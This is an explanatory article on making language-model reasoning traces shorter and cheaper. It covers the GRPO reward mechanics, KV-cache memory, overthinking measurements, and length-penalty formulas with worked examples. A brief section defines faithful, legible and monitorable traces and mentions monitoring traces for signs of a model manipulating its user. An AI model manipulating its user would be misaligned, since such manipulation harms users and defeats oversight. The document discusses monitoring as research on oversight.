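# Shortening the reasoning traces of language models: length penalties, early stopping and compressed reasoning

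## Reasoning traces and what they cost

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of words even when the answer is a single number. Models that write long traces solve many more problems in mathematics, science and programming than earlier models did, but every word of a trace takes computing time and memory. Since late 2024, researchers have proposed many ways to shorten traces or reduce the computation they need while keeping the answers correct. How well these methods work depends on how a model produces a trace and on why training makes traces long.

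### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words.

The model writes one token at a time. It takes in the question and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, write the step as

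yₖ₊₁ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

where x is the question, y₁ to yₖ are the tokens so far, and p is the model. Writing stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end.

Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a longer trace gives the model more computation to use on a problem. The model can also build on intermediate results it has already written. But it cannot delete anything, so a mistake stays in the text and the correction has to come after it. Here is an invented trace for a simple problem, finding the original price of a jacket that sells for $60 after a 25% discount.

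> The jacket costs 60 dollars now. 25% of 60 is 15, so the full price was 75. Wait, the discount came off the full price, not off the 60. So 60 is 75% of the full price, and 60 / 0.75 = 80. Check: 25% of 80 is 20, and 80 − 20 = 60. The full price was 80 dollars.

The second sentence takes the percentage of the wrong number, the correction starts with "Wait", and a check follows. The problem needed only one line of arithmetic. Real traces have the same features but are longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often signal that the model is reconsidering what it wrote. Many models also put special markers before and after the trace, so software can separate it from the answer and hide it from the user.

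The question, the trace and the answer must all fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can work with at once. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The guide advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. A request that reaches its token limit can end before any answer appears, and the developer still pays for the trace.

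Most current models let the user set the reasoning effort. In the *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra responded to a 16-token request for a drawing with 1,906 tokens at the lowest setting and 12,638 at the highest, including the code for the drawing. Length also varies between models of similar ability. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks.

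### How training made traces long

Models learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the model that made the approach widely known. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

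Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been further trained to answer questions. It gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a definite result and programming tasks with test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its working between the right markers. As Raschka (2026) points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the reward does not assess the trace itself. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although it was not rewarded for length.

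The method that turns these rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts; DeepSeek used 16. A program scores each one, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of each correct rollout more probable and those of each wrong rollout less probable, in proportion to its advantage. To keep the change small, one further term limits how far a single update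 can move the probabilities, and another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so reinforcing a correct rollout also makes any wrong turns and unnecessary checks in it more likely.

Nothing in this scheme discourages length. Correct rollouts of 300 and 30,000 tokens both earn 1. An extra round of checking that rescues one attempt in a hundred therefore raises the average reward, even if it only lengthens the other ninety-nine. The only limit on length in DeepSeek's run was a cap of 32,768 tokens per rollout, which DeepSeek-AI doubled after about 8,200 training steps. Length and accuracy both jumped at that point, which suggests that the cap had been cutting some attempts short. Later methods include a length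 penalty in the reward.

Part of the growth may come from the way GRPO, in its common form, divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this division favours longer rollouts among wrong answers and shorter ones among correct answers. For example, a wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.58 pushes each of its tokens down by 0.00058 if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer, and accuracy held up.

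Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effect is small under GRPO because correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance. The effect is larger in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares probabilities for whole responses, because correct rollouts dominate and the bias makes responses shorter. The lack of a length penalty looks like the more general explanation, since it applies to any method that rewards only correctness.

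Researchers also disagree about what the added text contributes. DeepSeek-AI treats the model's growing tendency to reconsider its work as a skill that emerged in training. One version of the model stopped mid-equation to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then started again from the first line. But Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 mathematics problems and found the same kind of remark before any reinforcement learning. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. So a "wait" in a trace is weak evidence that the text after it was useful.

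### The memory a trace occupies

In each layer of the network, an operation known as attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones. For this the layer computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

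2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are parallel units of attention within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes a convenient example. The configuration file from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and numbers of 2 bytes each. One token therefore adds

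2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

or about 147 kilobytes, for a piece of text about four characters long. A trace of 32,000 tokens takes about 4.7 gigabytes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model a context length of 128,000 tokens, and a trace that filled it would need about 19 gigabytes. The model's own weights, at 2 bytes for each of roughly 8 billion parameters, take about 16.

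A server can load the weights once and share them among all its users, but every trace in progress needs its own cache. Eight users with traces of 32,000 tokens each would need about 38 gigabytes of cache in total. The cache would be four times as large if each of this model's 32 query heads, the units that do the comparing, had its own key-value head instead of sharing one with three others. Actual memory use also depends on the serving software and on whether it stores the numbers at lower precision.

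Attention rereads the cached keys and values for every new token, so the ten-thousandth token of a trace requires about ten times as much reading as the thousandth. Arora and Zanette note that the total work of attention grows with the square of the trace's length, while the cache grows linearly.

### Overthinking

Overthinking means continuing to reason after the trace already contains the information needed for the right answer. The best-known example is in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reports what happened when QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, was asked what 2 plus 3 is. Its response gave 13 separate solutions in 901 tokens. The right answer appeared after 39 tokens, or 4% of the total. The model then counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic.

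Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary test problems when they gave three sets of mathematics problems to this model and to DeepSeek-R1. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it. Both models produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, although hard problems took more tokens overall.

Newer measurements show a similar pattern. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer, whether or not that answer was right. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured accuracy instead, sampling 16 answers at each of many points along traces from six models. The traces averaged 8,281 tokens, and 41% to 74% of the thinking, depending on the model,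 came after accuracy peaked.

The harm differed by subject. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the extra thinking was mostly wasted, lowering final accuracy by less than 2 percentage points from its peak. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 17 points. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and on a multiple-choice test like GPQA a model can settle on the right option for a while by luck.

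All these figures are calculated using the correct answer, which a model does not have while it is reasoning. Even after it reaches the right answer, it cannot be sure of it, and rechecking sometimes catches an error. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks the first sentence at which a checker can confirm a correct answer, but does not assume that everything after it is redundant. The percentages are better read as an upper limit on the savings from stopping early than as an estimate of them.

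### What a trace tells a reader

Text that adds nothing to the answer may still help someone who wants to check how the model reached it. When OpenAI introduced o1, it said that developers could one day monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user, assuming the traces were "faithful and legible". These two terms and a third, monitorable, recur in the debate over short traces:

- A trace is legible if a typical person can follow it without help, the test used in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025).
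- A trace is faithful if it states the considerations that in fact drove the answer.
- A trace is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect some behaviour of interest more accurately than a simple baseline would, such as always guessing the most common verdict.

The definitions of faithfulness and monitorability follow *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which argues that evidence for one does not establish the other. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how they define legibility and measure faithfulness.

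### Four views of the waste

Researchers who want reasoning to use less compute and memory disagree about what to cut. Many try to shorten the trace, which they think wastes words on repeated checks and abandoned approaches. They penalise length in training, stop the trace early or prune it. Others leave the text unchanged and save memory by keeping only the part of the KV cache that the model still needs. A third group would replace the single long attempt with several short ones and choose among their answers. The most radical view is that using words at all is wasteful, and that a model should do more of its intermediate work in hidden vectors or in repeated passes through its own layers.

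## Penalising length in the training reward

The most direct way to shorten reasoning traces is to train with a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer rollouts. In early 2025, several research groups used length penalties to further train models that already wrote long traces. Some developers now use similar penalties to give a model several effort settings.

### Why shorter traces might be enough

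Supporters of length penalties argue that models can already solve many problems briefly, so training only has to make the brief solutions more common. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, tested the first claim on two early reasoning models by sampling 512 solutions to each of 64 competition problems and sorting each problem's solutions into four groups by length. For Marco-o1, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 81.1% in the shortest group to 75.3% in the longest. For QwQ-32B-Preview, accuracy was about the same in the shortest group (44.9%) and the longest (45.3%), and highest in the second-shortest (49.9%).

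These figures show that the models could often reach the right answer with a short trace but did not reliably do so. They do not prove that the extra text was useless, because attempts get longer when the model runs into difficulty, and some of them succeed only because it kept going.

The training is also quick. Arora and Zanette used 3,200 mathematics problems and 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about 20 hours. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics in that time, so it could probably already produce the short solutions. Training cut their 7-billion-parameter model's trace for "How much is 1+1?" from more than a page about apples, fingers, Boolean algebra and the axioms of arithmetic to three sentences.

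Models trained this way also seem to keep their reasoning short on other subjects and levels of difficulty, as Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* when they trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Shorter traces may also make answers more consistent. In *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of the field, Yue, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that overthinking can make answers more variable.

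In theory, a length penalty need not reduce accuracy if every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, regardless of length. A model can then get the highest reward only by always being correct, and length matters only in choosing among correct solutions. Arora and Zanette prove this for an idealised model that can learn any set of responses to any problem. A real model cannot adjust its response to each problem separately, so a habit it learns on easy problems can affect how it handles hard ones.

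### Comparing rollouts for the same problem

Nobody knows in advance how many tokens a problem needs. One solution is to judge each rollout against the others for the same problem. Arora and Zanette use the reward

reward = correct × (1 − a × σ(z)), with z = (length − mean) / std

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the number of tokens in the rollout. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for that problem. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a single very long rollout cannot distort the reward. The constant a (0 ≤ a < 1) sets the strength of the penalty.

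Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, places each rollout on a scale between the shortest and the longest in its group:

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct rollout receives this amount as its length reward. A wrong rollout receives it only when the amount is negative and otherwise gets 0, so a wrong answer never gets a positive reward for being short. Kimi Team multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

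Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three are correct, with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong and has 4,000. The correct rollouts have a mean length of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 816, so their z-values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the sigmoid turns these into 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. The two formulas then give:

| Rollout | Sigmoid reward, a = 0.4 | Shortest-to-longest length reward |
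| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | −0.50 |

The first column is the whole reward, while the second excludes the reward for correctness. If a right answer adds 1 and the weight is also 1, the totals for the second formula are 1.50, 1.17, 0.83 and −0.50, so both formulas rank the rollouts in the same order.

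Arora and Zanette calculate each rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from its own reward. Without a penalty, each correct rollout in the example would have an advantage of +0.33. With the penalty, the three advantages are +0.41, +0.27 and +0.12. Training still makes the 3,000-token solution more likely, but its advantage is less than a third of the shortest solution's.

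The formulas differ more in how they treat wrong answers. If the wrong rollout had 500 tokens, the sigmoid rewards would stay the same, because wrong rollouts do not count toward the mean or standard deviation. Under the Kimi formula, the wrong rollout would get no length reward, but it would become the shortest rollout, which would lower the length rewards of the correct rollouts to 0.30, −0.10 and −0.50.

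When every rollout is wrong, the sigmoid formula gives them all a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The Kimi formula still penalises those in the longer half of the length range, so the model learns to use fewer tokens on problems it cannot solve. This reduces computation but discourages long searches that might eventually find an answer.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the effect of a. If all the rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only through the penalty, so doubling a doubles both the differences and the standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged. With only the three correct rollouts from the example, the shortest would have an advantage of +1.22 whether a was 0.4 or 0.05. Arora and Zanette left out this division because length and accuracy both fell sharply when they tried it.

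Kimi Team had a different difficulty: an early penalty slowed learning. They trained the model without one at first and switched it on later.

### Comparing rollouts with a fixed standard

Luo and colleagues measure progress against the model as it was before training. They sample 12 or 16 solutions to each problem from this reference model and record their average length and accuracy. The reward is

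R = (average reference length / length) − 1 + λ × (correct − average reference accuracy)

The first part is positive for a rollout shorter than the reference average and negative for a longer one. The second part compares correctness with how often the reference model solved the problem, weighted by λ = 2. If the reference model solved a problem 90% of the time, a correct answer adds only 0.2, so length matters more. If it solved the problem 10% of the time, a correct answer adds 1.8.

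Luo and colleagues train on the reference solutions, so they don't have to generate new ones at every step. If the four rollouts above were the reference sample, the average length would be 2,500 tokens and the accuracy 75%. The correct rollouts would receive rewards of 2.00, 0.75 and 0.33, and the wrong one −1.88.

Unlike the other two formulas, this one can reward a wrong answer for being short. If the wrong rollout had 500 tokens instead of 4,000, it would earn 0.75, while the correct 2,000-token rollout would earn 0.31.

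None of these rewards lets a user choose a length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the choice in the prompt. They add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their first model, L1-Exact, is

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a rollout loses as much for being 500 tokens too short as for being 500 too long. To earn the full reward, the model has to reach the target length even on an easy problem. With α at 0.0003, a correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7.

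A second model, L1-Max, treats the number as a limit:

reward = correct × clip(α × (limit − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

"Clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. A correct answer that uses exactly the permitted length earns 0.5. With the same α, it earns 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under the limit and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens over. Because the reward falls gradually, the model can learn from correct answers that run slightly over the limit, which a hard cut-off would score the same as complete failures.

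### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Arora and Zanette trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They tested five values of a on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, at grade-school level; MATH500, a sample of competition problems; and the 2024 AIME. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

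| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 92.6% (1,626) | 93.3% (4,044) | 55.7% (13,173) |
| a = 0 | 93.6% (1,346) | 92.7% (3,340) | 53.7% (11,725) |
| a = 0.05 | 92.7% (943) | 92.3% (3,259) | 56.0% (10,768) |
| a = 0.1 | 91.7% (813) | 92.1% (2,824) | 51.3% (10,893) |
| a = 0.2 | 88.9% (249) | 88.3% (1,978) | 53.3% (9,209) |
| a = 0.4 | 82.3% (106) | 83.3% (1,719) | 51.3% (9,832) |

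With a set to 0.1, the model used half as many tokens on GSM8K and 30% fewer on MATH500, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. At 0.4, it fell by 10 points on both sets, and Arora and Zanette suspect that length dropped too quickly for the model to adapt. The AIME results are harder to interpret because the exam has only 30 problems, so even with ten attempts at each, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

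Reinforcement learning without the penalty (a = 0) already shortened the responses, and on MATH500 it accounts for more than half of the reduction at a = 0.1. Arora and Zanette suggest that the original models had room to improve because they had learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1, or that the training problems were too easy to need long traces. Compared with a = 0, which is therefore the fairer baseline, a penalty of 0.2 removed more than 80% of the tokens on GSM8K and about 21% on the AIME, so the model cut much more where the problems were easy.

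With a set to 0.1, training raised the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.3% to 83.2%, while the model used about as many tokens as before. Imitating short solutions worked much less well. When Arora and Zanette trained the larger model on its own shortest correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, its AIME score dropped from 55.7% to 20%.

Luo and colleagues report shorter solutions with no loss of accuracy. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, Marco-o1's solutions shrank from 932 to 554 tokens and its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8%. For QwQ-32B-Preview, length fell from 1,717 to 1,121 tokens and accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.3%. Even with λ at 0, which removes correctness from the reward, Marco-o1 scored 74.8%. These results strongly support the view that much of the text was unnecessary, at least on problems that a model usually solves in a couple of thousand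 tokens.

The loss of accuracy is clearer on harder problems. Kimi Team trained a short-answer version of k1.5 with the length reward and a lower cap on rollout length. It scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length version scored 77.5%.

Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model that its developers had trained with up to 24,000 tokens per rollout. Their own budget limited them to 4,000. For a fair comparison, they also trained a copy with the same 4,000-token cap but no length target. Across four sets of mathematics problems, L1-Max matched this copy and L1-Exact did about 1% worse. Both did worse than the original model, which could use more tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the original scored 40.2% and L1-Max 27.3%.

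L1 controls length well on average. On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's mean response length was within about 3% of the target, although overshoots and undershoots partly cancel in this mean. The root-mean-square error for individual responses was 18%, and another 500 training steps reduced it to 10%. On general-knowledge questions, which were not part of the training, the mean error was about 41%.

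At short lengths, L1-Max outperformed the much larger GPT-4o, averaging 47.8% on the mathematics problems with 816 tokens per response, compared with 45.6% with 840. But L1-Max is a specialist model, and GPT-4o still did better on OlympiadBench, one of the four problem sets.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) caution that a shorter trace may only mean that the model stopped sooner. L1 seems to have learned to do more than stop sooner. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model under budget forcing, which cuts the trace off at the limit. L1 saved space partly by checking less. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about half as frequent in its 512-token responses as in its 4,096-token ones.

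One of their examples shows the risk of a short trace. L1 had to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. In its 512-token trace, it set up the problem correctly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, which led to a wrong final answer. With 3,600 tokens, it added the numbers correctly and solved the problem.

### From length penalties to effort settings

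Users rarely know how many tokens a problem will take, so an exact target is hard to choose. *E1* presents a reinforcement-learning method that lets the user choose a relative level of effort instead. At the highest level, the model adapts the length of its trace to the problem's difficulty.

Commercial effort settings follow the same idea. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, selected by a line in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's request. OpenAI has not published how it trained these settings, but Raschka describes two likely methods. Developers can include the effort label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and apply a heavier length penalty when the label is "low", or they can show the model example responses of the right length for each label. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined the two.

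Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has published more about Inkling, its open model. Its effort setting is a number between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the system prompt contained this number, and each token had a cost that depended on it. The company has not given the exact formula, but Raschka describes a reward that probably works like this:

reward = score for the answer − cost per token at the chosen effort × number of tokens

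Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each token subtracts 0.00001 at high effort and 0.0001 at low effort. A 1,000-token check is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 1 percentage point at high effort, or more than 10 points at low effort. One model can learn both thresholds because the prompt indicates which penalty applies.

Other developers train a separate model for each level and then merge their behaviour into one model. DeepSeek V4 has three modes: one without a trace, Think High and Think Max. According to Raschka, DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each mode, and gave Think Max a longer context window and a smaller length penalty than Think High. The final model learned from the specialists through on-policy distillation, writing its own responses and learning to match the probabilities that the specialists assigned to each token.

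Moonshot AI did the same on a larger scale for Kimi K3, training nine specialists, one for each combination of effort level (low, high or max) and area (general tasks, general agents or coding agents). It trained the max-effort specialists first, then lowered the thinking budget to produce the others. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over the budget scores −1. A correct answer over the budget thus scores lower than a wrong one within it, the reverse of the ordering in Arora and Zanette's reward.

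NVIDIA relied more on examples for the medium setting of Nemotron 3 Ultra. It used responses that gpt-oss-120b had written at medium effort, then applied length-based rewards to about 2.5% of the prompts in reinforcement learning. At least one developer, Naver, has used the L1 rewards directly. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training Naver's Korean-focused model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward and 100 with L1-Max, using budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

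Setting names vary between models. T-Systems, a German company that hosts AI models, lists low, medium, high and xhigh in its documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Tinfoil, another hosting company, lists low, high and max for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and five values for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from none to max. "High" is the middle of three settings for Kimi K3.1 Pro but the top of three for gpt-oss, so two models at the same setting may not use similar numbers of tokens.

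## Why plain length penalties cost accuracy, and how later methods repair them

A length penalty reduces a model's reward for each token it generates. If the penalty is too strong, the model can get more reward by shortening its reasoning, even when that makes some of its correct answers wrong. Later methods mostly keep the penalty but change when it applies, how strong it is, or which parts of the trace it applies to.

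### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, give a clear example of the damage. They wanted to show why penalising words might not be enough, because their own method moves part of the trace into hidden vectors. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using GRPO with the reward

reward = correct − 0.005 × number of tokens

After 50 steps, the average response on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens. Accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet applying the formula to these averages shows that the reward went up:

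| | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 |
| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.416 − 0.241 = 0.175 |
| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 |

Cutting 49 tokens raised the average reward by 0.245, while the loss in accuracy lowered it by only 0.183. The training worked as designed, but the reward was flawed. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the same change would have lowered the average reward from 0.46 to 0.33.

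On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the average reward started at −0.33, below the 0 a model would get for writing nothing. It rose to −0.12 as accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%.

The trade-off set by the length penalty does not explain all of the lost accuracy. On MultiArith, an easier set, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9%, and the average reward also fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75. The model seems to have learned to reason briefly and continued to do so on problems where this did not increase the reward.

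This is a harsh test of length penalties because the model's traces were already only about 78 tokens long, so there was little to remove. The penalty also applied to wrong answers, so, as with the Kimi formula, the model could get a higher reward by stopping early on problems it could not solve.

### Other causes of damage

Even a well-chosen length penalty can do harm, because the model learns only from its own attempts. If the penalty makes them all short early in training, the model stops producing the long attempts that might have solved harder problems. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, warn that penalising length naively can suppress this exploration and destabilise training.

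A fixed length penalty also applies the same rate to easy and hard problems. At 0.00005 per token, a 500-token solution is penalized 0.025 and a 10,000-token solution 0.5, even if neither contains an unnecessary word. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this the "difficulty-penalty mismatch".

A penalty on a whole rollout also lowers the advantage of every token in it, including the ones that helped solve the problem. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided traces into steps and measured how much each step increased the model's confidence in the correct answer. Most steps made little or no difference. Only 4% produced a large gain, and that share was smaller in longer traces. This measure probably overstates how many steps are unnecessary, since a step that sets up an equation may be needed even if confidence rises only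 when the model solves it.

The averaging in GRPO can worsen this problem. Liu and colleagues showed that dividing each rollout's contribution by its length favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. A length penalty strengthens the preference for short correct answers. Suppose it gives a correct 1,000-token rollout an advantage of 0.41 and a correct 3,000-token rollout 0.12. Dividing by length then reinforces each token in the shorter rollout about ten times as strongly as each token in the longer one, compared with about three times without the division.

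Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO by Liu and colleagues, drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared GRPO's averaging with DAPO's. GRPO's version was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers were much longer than correct ones, but it trained stably on a model that already wrote long traces. They attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary within a problem. The standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the other model.

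### Applying the penalty later or less often

One repair is to wait until the model is doing well. Yuan and colleagues call theirs a lazy penalty. It applies only if three conditions hold:

- The answer is correct.
- Accuracy in training is already improving steadily.
- The response exceeds the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance.

On logic problems, average response length over the training steps fell by 40% and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, length fell by 33% and performance held steady. Because these averages cover the training steps, the shorter responses also reduced the compute needed for training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related method, Short-RL, that can switch the penalty off when accuracy drops.

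*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2025) penalises length only when all eight rollouts for a problem are correct. Rollouts up to the median length are not penalised, and beyond it the penalty rises linearly to 1 for the longest. In a group of four, for example, correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0. If one of the four were wrong, the other three would each earn 1.

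They tried this on MiMo-7B-RL, Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Problems that the model had already mastered made up 10% of each batch, and the rest served ordinary training for accuracy. Length fell steadily, at a growing cost in accuracy:

| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
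| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

Penalties that started at a fixed length, either 18,000 or 26,000 tokens, shortened responses more slowly.

In a further experiment, Li, Duo and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed in every run when training went on too long, and collapsed sooner when mastered problems made up more of the batch. The model began to give wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. They attribute this to the penalty disappearing when the model fails a problem. A long correct rollout on a mastered problem gets a negative advantage, while rollouts that are all wrong get an advantage of zero, so training does not discourage failure. They therefore stop this training early and return to rewarding accuracy alone.

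This second phase recovers accuracy but reverses much of the reduction in length. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15 steps of compression shortened responses by 21%, but after 145 more steps of accuracy training the net reduction was 10%. A second round raised accuracy to more than 1 point above the starting level but left responses only 3% shorter. The paper's summary reports reductions of 20% to 40% with comparable or higher accuracy. On competition mathematics, however, the largest reductions and the gains in accuracy came from different stages of training.

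### Adjusting the strength of the penalty

The penalty can also vary with difficulty. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the penalty per token by the share of rollouts that solve the problem. With 16 rollouts, a problem that the model solves every time gets the full penalty, and a problem that it solves once gets a sixteenth of it.

Other methods adjust the length penalty during training. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises or lowers it according to the model's accuracy, and reports responses less than half as long with comparable accuracy. The adjustable penalty also avoided the collapse in training that a fixed penalty risked.

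Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, start from a target length instead. They treat training as a constrained problem, maximising the average reward for correctness while keeping the average length at or below the target. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price for breaking the constraint. Training alternates between two updates. In one, the model learns from the reward

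reward = clip(r − λ × max(0, length / target − 1), −1, 1)

where r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. The other changes the price:

new λ = clip(λ + α × (average length / target − 1), 0, 1)

Here α sets the size of the change. Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens, the average length is 9,000 and α is 0.005. The average is 125% over the target, so λ rises by 0.005 × 1.25 = 0.00625. Once the average drops below the target, λ falls.

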